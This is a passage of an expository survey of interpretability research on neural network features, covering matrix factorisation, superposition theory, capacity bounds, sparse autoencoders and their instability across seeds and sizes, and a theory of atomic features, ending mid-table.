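Suppose we record n activation vectors and stack them as the rows of an n × d matrix A. If the layer has only a small number m of features, A is approximately the product of two smaller matrices, C and F. Each row of F is a feature direction, and each row of C lists the m coefficients for one input. Researchers can therefore search for the m-dimensional subspace that approximately contains the activations.

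Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the C and F that minimize the total squared distance between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. It first picks the direction along which the activations extend furthest on average, then does the same among the directions orthogonal to that one, and so on. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other m directions give a smaller error. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average activation.

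A method can reconstruct activations well without finding the variables they represent. In the invented layer from earlier, a French statement was 5 f_1, an English question was 5 f_2, and a French question was 5 f_1 + 5 f_2. From these three vectors, SVD returns (f_1 + f_2)/√2 and then (f_1 − f_2)/√2. PCA returns the same two directions in the opposite order. Neither method finds f_1 ("French") or f_2 ("question"), even though these are also orthogonal and reconstruct the data equally well.

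Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in C or F. This suits activations just after a ReLU, and features that can't be present in negative amounts. Suppose the three activations were (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). Vectors without negative entries can add up to (5, 0) only if each has a zero in second place, so one of the two features must be (1, 0). Likewise, (0, 5) requires the other feature to be (0, 1), so NMF recovers both variables.

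| Method | Directions | Coefficients | Effect of asking for one more feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Orthogonal | Any sign | Earlier features stay the same |
| PCA | Orthogonal, measured from the average activation | Any sign | Earlier features stay the same |
| NMF | No negative entries | Never negative | Every feature may change |

The last column shows a drawback of NMF, because researchers don't know the correct m in advance. Finding the best factorization is also computationally intractable in general, so they settle for one that small changes can't improve.

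All three methods score a direction by how much it helps reconstruct the activations, which may be only weakly related to its effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues describe a variant by Graziani and others that ranks SVD's directions by both their size and how strongly the output depends on them.

### AlphaZero's 36 features

McGrath and colleagues applied NMF to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs a vector of 256 numbers for every square of the chessboard. Hänni and colleagues set out the procedure:

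1. Choose one block and record its output for 10,000 positions. With 64 squares per position, this gives 640,000 activation vectors.
2. Choose the number of features. McGrath and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 36.
3. Use NMF to find a 640,000 × 36 matrix of coefficients and a 36 × 256 matrix of directions.
4. For one feature and one position, shade each square of the board according to the feature's coefficient there.

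The two matrices contain about 23 million numbers, compared with 164 million in the original data. People could make at least some sense of many of the resulting pictures. One feature, for example, seemed to mark the opponent's developed diagonal moves. Other researchers used NMF on a network that plays a video game, where one feature responded to coins, and on a language model, where features responded to pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

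These studies show that NMF can find directions with recognizable meanings, but not that AlphaZero has 36 features, because NMF returns however many features the researcher requests. If the block had thousands of features, NMF would still have returned 36, and each might have been a blend of features that tend to occur together.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training ever produces more features than dimensions. They built small networks whose true features they knew because they had generated them. Each coefficient c_i is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network stores the m coefficients as the usual weighted sum a, which has only d entries, and then tries to recover each one:

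ĉ_i = ReLU(f_i · a + β_i)

Here ĉ_i is the estimate of c_i, and β_i is a bias. Training sets the biases and the vectors f_i, whose lengths may differ from 1. If f_i has a length near zero, the network has dropped feature i. The loss for one input is the sum of I_i (c_i − ĉ_i)² over all features, where the weight I_i measures how important feature i is. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

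One experiment had 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 70 percent as important as the one before. The linear network always stored the five most important features orthogonally and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, first for the less important features and eventually for the most important ones too.

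The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, shows why. The network can store the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it can set f_1 = 1 and f_2 = −1, so that a = c_1 − c_2. If only the second feature is active, with a coefficient of 0.8, then a = −0.8. The reading for the second feature is 0.8, which is correct, and the reading for the first is −0.8, which the ReLU correctly changes to 0. The estimates are wrong only when both features are active. If each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 for dropping a feature and p²/3 for sharing the dimension.

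| Chance that each feature is active | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better once p falls below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch between strategies in trained networks.

Without the ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that as the two features in this case become sparser, the ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variation in both, while the best linear decoder recovers only half. Elhage and colleagues explain that in a linear network, the harm from an extra feature's interference is always at least as great as the benefit of storing the feature.

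A ReLU by itself removes only negative interference. When five features form a pentagon in a plane, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds 0.31 of its value to its neighbors' readings. A negative bias can remove such small positive values. It also reduces the correct readings, and the network compensates by lengthening the vectors.

In the trained networks, feature vectors form pentagons, triangles, tetrahedra and opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect this geometry is at least partly specific to their setup. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained a larger version with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 active at a time. In narrow layers, some features ended up with vectors of similar length and the rest with vectors of almost zero length, although nothing distinguished the two groups before training. The network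 still stored more features than the layer had dimensions. Wider layers stored more features, and wide enough layers stored them all. When some features were active more often than others, the network was more likely to store the frequent ones.

### The noise from fifty features

In a layer with thousands of dimensions, features can overlap much less than in a pentagon. Two random unit vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4,096. The overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative. Arranging the vectors carefully can't reduce the overlap much further. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a theorem that for any set of many more than d unit vectors, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√d.

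Suppose 50 features are active, each with a coefficient of 1, and we take the dot product of the activation with the direction of an inactive feature. The correct answer is 0, but each active feature adds an error of about 1/64. Because the signs are random, most of these errors cancel, and the total is typically √50/64, or about 0.11. The formula that Guo and colleagues use for this noise gives the same value.

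An active feature therefore reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, each give or take 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 separates them well. If the dictionary has a million features and the noise follows a bell curve, only about three inactive features per input will cross the threshold.

If the 50 overlaps all had the same sign, the errors would add up to 50/64, or about 0.8, and the inactive feature would look active. In a dictionary of a million random directions, if the 50 active features were the ones that overlap most with the feature we are reading, the error would be about 3.2, more than three times the reading of an active feature. Such a combination would almost never arise if the active features were picked at random, but in real text they aren't.

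### How many dimensions are enough

The number of dimensions a layer needs depends on whether it must handle such unlucky combinations. Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the correct value, whichever k features are active. One way to guarantee this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that k of them can't add up to more than ε. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log m / d), so d must grow as k² log m.

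They also prove that no other arrangement does much better, even if the reading vectors b_i differ from the feature directions. The proof uses the table of all dot products b_i · f_j. For accurate readings, this table needs values near 1 on its diagonal and small values elsewhere. A large table of this form must have high rank (roughly, the number of independent rows), by a known theorem, but the rank can't exceed d. So if d is too small, every large group of features must include a pair that interferes. A result from graph theory then implies that some feature gets interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and when those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

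A nonlinear decoder needs far fewer dimensions. Results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover any k active features out of m exactly. The decoder finds the list of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the activation. This requires solving for all the coefficients together instead of taking one dot product for each feature.

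Ivanitskiy and colleagues relax the other requirement by requiring the decoder to work only for nearly all random combinations of on-off features. Their decoder takes one dot product per feature, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Roughly k log m dimensions are then enough.

| Combinations that must be readable | Decoder | Dimensions, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| All | Nonlinear search | k log(m/k) is enough |
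| All | One dot product per feature | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
| Nearly all random ones | One dot product per feature, then a bias and ReLU | k log m is enough |

With 50 active features out of a million, k log(m/k) is about 500 and k² log m is about 35,000. These figures leave out constant factors, which matter a lot here. To keep errors within 0.5, the explicit construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 550,000 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees this accuracy for only about four active features at once. A layer of that size can still work well with 50 if the combinations that cause large errors are rare, as in the noise calculation.

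In every row of the table, m appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit. Sparsity affects capacity much more than the size of the dictionary does.

Garg and colleagues also prove that following the dot product with a bias and an activation function such as ReLU barely changes the requirement for all combinations. Such a function never reverses the order of two readings, so if an inactive feature can have a higher reading than an active one, no bias or ReLU will fix that. The ReLU could still make superposition possible in the toy model because that network's loss is an average. Training can lower the average by removing small errors on common combinations, even if this causes large errors on rare ones.

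These bounds apply to storing features, but a network also has to compute with them. In a 2024 paper on computation in superposition, Hänni and colleagues consider a layer that must determine, for every pair of m features, whether both are active. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or about 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features. They construct a layer in which each neuron serves many pairs, and when the inputs are sparse, the number of neurons needed grows only as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Sharing neurons therefore doesn't rule out computation, though Shi and colleagues cite a proof that for some families of tasks, computing the answers takes more width than storing them.

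### When interference helps

Most of this theory treats interference as noise and assumes that features occur independently. Prieto and colleagues tested what happens when features have the correlations found in real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and treated each word as a feature. A word's coefficient is 1 if the word appears in a given chunk of text and 0 if it doesn't. They trained the toy network on about 1.6 million chunks.

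Interference can help when two words always appear together. Suppose both have the vector 1/√2 in a single dimension. When both are present, the activation is √2, and the reading for each word is 1, which is correct. Half of each reading comes from the word itself and half from interference by the other. The two words share one dimension without error or a ReLU. If one ever appeared alone, both readings would be 0.5.

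The trained networks use the same method. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so when both words are present, "December" strengthens the reading for "Christmas". The directions for the months form a circle, and if a text mentions all the months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

Words related to the Beatles depended even more on interference. When the input contained only the word "Beatles" or a band member's surname, the network barely recovered it. In real chunks of text, it recovered more than half of the variation in these words. In 81 percent of the chunks that contained "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover it. The ReLU and a negative bias still mattered because they kept "Beatles" out of the reconstructions of texts about similar subjects that didn't mention the band.

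Training favored this arrangement when the layer was narrow or when weight decay penalized large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature vectors. If the network filters out interference with a ReLU, each stored feature needs a vector of about length 1, so the total is about m, or 10,000 for 10,000 words in 800 dimensions. If it relies on correlations, the total is only d, or 800 in the same example. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a 200-dimensional layer. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions unless weight decay was used.

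Both mechanisms can operate in the same layer. In one 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. All of these words overlapped with others.

The contrast between few features and many is therefore less sharp than it first seemed. This network's dictionary has 12 times as many features as the network has dimensions, but for some words the network does what PCA would do. Prieto and colleagues describe PCA as a form of superposition in which correlated features reinforce one another. Elhage and colleagues had seen an early sign of this in a toy network, which stored the sum of two features when they always occurred together and it had room for only one.

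This also affects how to interpret studies like the one on AlphaZero. If 36 directions reconstruct a layer well, the layer might have 36 variables, or it might have thousands that tend to occur together. We can't tell from the experiments with words which is more common in large models, because the researchers chose words as the features and the network only had to reproduce its input. Prieto and colleagues also don't have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates.

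### Tests for telling few from many

Hänni and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with a list of possible experiments:

- Retrain the weights into and out of one layer from a new random start, keeping the other weights fixed. Then check whether SVD or a sparse autoencoder finds the same features again.
- Do the same with a wider layer, and check whether the original features are among those of the wider one.
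- Train a second model that keeps only the largest few activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If this forces each feature onto its own neuron, the model should perform as well as the original only if there are at most d features.
- Train a sparse autoencoder twice and compare the results, or fix some of its directions at random and see whether it learns to ignore them.
- Train an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on most of its units but not on a small group. The small group might capture dense features while the others capture sparse ones.

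The first two tests are harder than they seem because retraining can move a feature to different neurons, which could completely change its direction in the new layer. Comparing coefficients across inputs would avoid this problem. The third test relies on the filter aligning features with neurons.

Some of the later evidence for many features is indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compares toy networks with little superposition to ones with a lot. The effect of width on the loss depends on how common the features are when there is little superposition, but when there is a lot, the loss is inversely proportional to width almost regardless of feature frequency. The paper reports that real language models follow the second pattern and agree quantitatively with the toy model. But this agreement doesn't identify any features, and something other than superposition might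 produce the same relationship between width and loss.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of directions from language models. This is weaker evidence for many features than it seems, because the researchers choose how many directions an autoencoder can learn. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

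### Dense features found by sparse methods

Sparse autoencoders have also produced evidence of dense features, although their training discourages such features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examines several autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The two most active features were the same in all of them. One grew stronger later in the text and was active on about 40 percent of tokens, and the other grew stronger earlier in the text and was active on about 35 percent. Another recurring feature responded to repetition and was active on about 20 percent.

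Such features evidently reflect something in a model's activations rather than a side effect of how the autoencoders are trained. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. When they removed the part of the activations spanned by the dense features and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the part spanned by an equal number of sparse features, dense ones appeared as before. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes.

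Many of the dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sparse autoencoders of this kind allow only non-negative coefficients, so they need two features to represent both directions along one line. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had also found opposite pairs in GPT-2 Small but suspected a training failure, because the less active member of each pair seemed to have no clear meaning.

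Sun and colleagues could interpret some of the dense features. Several tracked how far a token was from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. One pair was closely related to the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, and removing it changed that uncertainty. In a late layer, 21 dense features raised or lowered the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. It makes sense for features like these to be dense, because every token has a position and every prediction has some degree of uncertainty.

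These results suggest that a layer can combine a fairly small number of dense directions with many more sparse ones. Sun and colleagues propose designing autoencoders that reserve some capacity for dense directions, much like the last experiment on the 2023 list. They explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they warn that some may be blends of sparse ones. Even where the dense part of the activations is real, the autoencoder may have split it into the wrong directions. The true dense features are nearly always active together, so mixtures of them reconstruct the activations as well as the features themselves do, as happened when SVD mixed "French" with "question".

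## Whether the decomposition is unique

If features are the variables a network computes with, there should be one correct set of feature directions, and any good method should find it. In 2023, Hänni and colleagues proposed training a sparse autoencoder twice and comparing the results. Several groups have now done this, and the two dictionaries of features usually match only in part. It is still unclear whether this is because the autoencoders are flawed or because no single correct dictionary exists.

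### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce an activation vector a after passing it through a wide hidden layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes one coefficient for each feature:

c_j = ReLU(b_j · a + β_j)

Here b_j is the vector that reads feature j, and β_j is a bias. The second half, the decoder, turns the coefficients into a reconstruction â:

â = o + c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_m f_m

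The vector o is a fixed offset, and researchers choose the number of features m. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them to reduce this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

‖a − â‖² + λ (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The directions f_j are constrained to length 1. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

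In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 f_3 and 1.2 f_1 + 1.6 f_2, so the reconstruction error is zero either way. The coefficients add up to 2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty favors the first. Many recent autoencoders use a method called TopK, which has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. TopK doesn't favor small coefficients over large ones as long as at most k of them are active.

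Some algorithms for finding sparse combinations are more powerful than autoencoders, but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, worried that these might recover features the model can't access. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model can probably access any feature the autoencoder finds.

The reconstruction is only approximate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

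### When one feature implies another

Researchers can test an autoencoder on data whose features they know before relying on it for a real model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) placed four orthogonal feature directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was active on 25 percent of the inputs and the others on 5 percent each, always with a coefficient of 1. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered all four perfectly.

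They then made one change, allowing the second feature to be active only when the first was, just as the word "short" can occur only where "starts with S" is true. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations, but its "starts with S" feature was no longer active on "short". Its feature for "short" had a new direction that combined those of the two original features.

This happens because the combined direction lowers the penalty. With the true directions, representing "short" takes two coefficients of 1, which add up to 2. With the combined direction (f_S + f_short)/√2, it takes only one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove that this arrangement, which they call feature absorption, lowers the loss.

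In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a learned feature was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for initial S as the first feature's direction was, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe.

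Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. A researcher who labels a feature from its strongest examples may therefore miss arbitrary exceptions, which is a serious problem if the feature is supposed to detect deception. But the autoencoder's training caused absorption even in toy data that satisfied the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so finding absorption in a real model isn't evidence against the hypothesis.

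### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three: one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes readable text. The one with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

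Bricken and colleagues call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several finer ones. The finer features can reflect real differences in what the model predicts. For example, the digit feature did much less than the letter feature to make digits more likely, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarize.

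On that view, large dictionaries should only refine small ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that only repeats information already in the smaller dictionary should make the reconstruction worse, because that information is then counted twice. Many features improved the reconstruction instead, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information entirely.

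Other features in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several features from a smaller one. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a direction for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also show how combined features can arise, using an invented example with three colors and three shapes. If the dictionary has room for all nine combinations, a sparsity penalty favors features like "blue square", because each input then needs one active feature instead of two.

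Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that making autoencoders larger is unlikely to produce such a set, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Only dictionaries of the same size could be identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

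An autoencoder's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the features of the two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. 42 percent of the features met this standard. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 features shared 30 percent of them.

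Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a single dictionary misses features that people would recognize. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and shouldn't be treated as a list of the features a model truly uses.

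In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 96 seeds, enough to estimate how often each feature recurs. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is much more than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. Most features fell near one of two extremes. About 52 percent recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. More training didn't eliminate the rarely recurring features, whose share leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

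The type of autoencoder mattered a great deal:

| Type of autoencoder | Features active per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The sparsity penalty gives the most repeatable features and the least accurate reconstructions. But repeatable features can still be incorrect. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, absorption lowers the loss regardless of the starting weights, so several runs could all learn the same incorrect features.

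A comparison with an untrained model gives better evidence that the recurring features reflect something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features recurred reliably, across a wide range of thresholds for what counts as a match. Automatically generated descriptions of these features could still score highly, so a plausible description is much weaker evidence of learning than recurrence is.

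Bricken and colleagues compared features across two separately trained language models. This is in one respect a harder test than comparing two decompositions of the same model, because the models could also differ. Across many tokens, a typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The researchers saw this as evidence that features are more than an artifact of the method, but took no position on whether models are actually composed of them.

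### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

A feature that fails to recur could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The directions that rarely recurred were concentrated in a part of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and this part was much the same for every seed.

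They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but the features they learned in it recurred across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly. The sum of the features in the plane can be described by two numbers, which many pairs of directions can reproduce. A layer that stores a concept as a curve would similarly allow autoencoders to use many different sets of directions.

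The artificial data had a correct decomposition that the autoencoders couldn't find, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove that none exists. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature in real models.

Removing a random selection of the unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. This difference in number roughly adjusts for unstable features being active less often. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader topics.

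### One very large direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite pattern among the most important features. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They attribute this to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few positions in the text. Because of these values, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers they studied lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can represent that direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (12, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and coefficient 12 gives this activation. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8)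 and coefficients of 10 each, because their second entries cancel.

TopK doesn't favor the first solution as long as both use at most k features, so the starting weights determine which one training finds. Removing one of the two features in the second solution leaves (6, −8), which includes a large component that wasn't in the original activation. This makes the feature look important, even though another run might not contain it. In four models, removing only this sideways component from the top 50 features caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage caused by removing the whole feature.

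The sparsity penalty is 12 for the first solution and 20 for the second, so it should favor the first. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. They also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised the share in the affected models from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

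These results can be consistent with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed features at random. Only about 1 percent of a dictionary's features jointly represent the dominant direction, so a random selection contains few of them. Delisle and Tan also found that, over whole dictionaries, important features were slightly more likely to recur. Because so few features represent the dominant direction, removing it hardly affected the total overlap between two dictionaries, which stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is unreliable, but most of the disagreement between runs must have other causes.

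The dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of accuracy. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the dominant direction. The autoencoder left 33 percent of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

### Assumptions built into the training

A sparse autoencoder's loss adds up the errors and penalties of separate activations, so shuffling the patches of an image wouldn't change it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that this amounts to assuming that neighboring patches have unrelated features. They show that activations in a vision model keep the structure of real photographs, where a staircase or an area of grass covers many neighboring patches. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often split such an object among several features,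 each inactive on some patches where it should be active.

Mencattini and colleagues added terms to an autoencoder's loss that encourage neighboring image patches to share features, while letting a second set of coefficients capture edges and small objects. This improved the recovery of known features in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data, but the result is less impressive because they generated the data with the same kind of spatial structure that their method assumes. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the features also matched objects and regions better, although the autoencoder reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

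The same activations can yield different dictionaries, depending on the assumptions researchers build into the training. A correct dictionary may still exist, but researchers can't find it unless those assumptions are right.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct dictionary may exist, and that if it does, we should expect roughly the disagreements we see between autoencoders. They postulate that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most k of m fixed directions, with no negative weights. They also assume that no combination of up to 2k of these directions comes close to canceling out.

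The last condition determines when a sparse description is unique. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k nonzero coefficients, gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero, which the condition rules out. The three directions in the plane satisfy the condition for k = 1 because no two of them lie on the same line, so 2 f_3 is the only way to write (1.2, 1.6) with one active feature. They don't satisfy it for k = 2 because f_3 is a combination of the other two.

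This assumes that we already know the directions. The uniqueness theorem is about the dictionary itself. Suppose another dictionary also satisfies the condition on canceling and reproduces every activation exactly. If it has the same size and the same k, it must consist of the same features. Whatever its size, it can't reproduce every activation using fewer than k active features at a time. A dictionary with fewer directions than the original must use at least 2k features for some activation.

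Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save space in a small vocabulary by replacing "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a field, they would then need both "sidewalktree" and a second invented word, "nosidewalk", so the combined word saves no space once trees and sidewalks occur separately.

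The theorem therefore needs a richness condition. Every set of k features must occur together on some inputs, with coefficients that vary freely. For k = 2, it isn't enough for "French" and "question" to occur together in one ratio, or in ten. Leask and colleagues' nine colored-shape features can replace the six color and shape features because their example doesn't meet this condition. No shape is both a square and a circle, and "blue" and "square" have the same ratio whenever they occur together.

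### What the theorem does not show

Real features also violate the richness condition. No word starts with both A and B, and the feature "short" is never active without the feature "starts with S". If a million features are active 50 at a time, the condition covers more than 10^235 different sets of features, and many of them must be contradictory.

When one feature implies another, the directions are no longer unique. For example, f_S + f_short equals 1.5 f_S + (f_short − 0.5 f_S), so a dictionary could use f_short − 0.5 f_S, rescaled to length 1, as its direction for "short". Both features would still be active on the same words. Peng and colleagues separately prove that, for such hierarchies, autoencoders can recover which inputs each feature is active on, though not its exact direction.

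The theorem also doesn't show that atomic features exist, only what follows if the postulate is true. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could make readers doubt the postulate. The sums must also leave no remainder. A unique description of the activations isn't necessarily the one the network computes with, because the theorem doesn't cover what later layers do.

### Tests on two embedding models

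Real autoencoders are inexact and probably too small, so Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle. If a dictionary has fewer directions than there are atomic features, and is trained with the right k to within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, it contains close copies of the most common atomic features. This requires that no feature is nearly always accompanied by another. Larger dictionaries contain copies of more atomic features.

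The guarantee is weak because it covers a feature only if that feature is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features that don't fit in the dictionary combined. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of guaranteed features. Autoencoders trained on simulated data recovered far more features than the guarantee covers.

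Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two text embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically so that a search engine can compare texts. The autoencoders had 512 to 131,072 features and were trained on about 90 million embeddings. As in the seed experiments, the threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7.

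If small dictionaries contain the most common atomic features, those features should reappear in every larger dictionary. In one model, 72.6 percent of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 reappeared in every larger dictionary, and in the other, 69.4 percent did. Common features were generally more likely to reappear than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 features shared between 26 and 59 percent of them, even when one had trained only on datasets that use Wikipedia and the other only on datasets that don't. Directions from PCA matched in at most 15 percent of cases, and usually almost none. However, PCA is an easy method to beat, because when activations vary about equally along two of its directions, a small change in the data can rotate both. Autoencoders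 trained on an untrained embedding model would be a stricter comparison.

The third prediction was more surprising. If splitting and absorption happen because a dictionary is too small or too sparse, the broad features that disappear should come back in a large enough one. Peng and colleagues looked for the feature that best detected words beginning with A, and measured how often it was active on words with particular second letters:

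| Features in the dictionary | Words starting with "ab" | "ap" | "as" | "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

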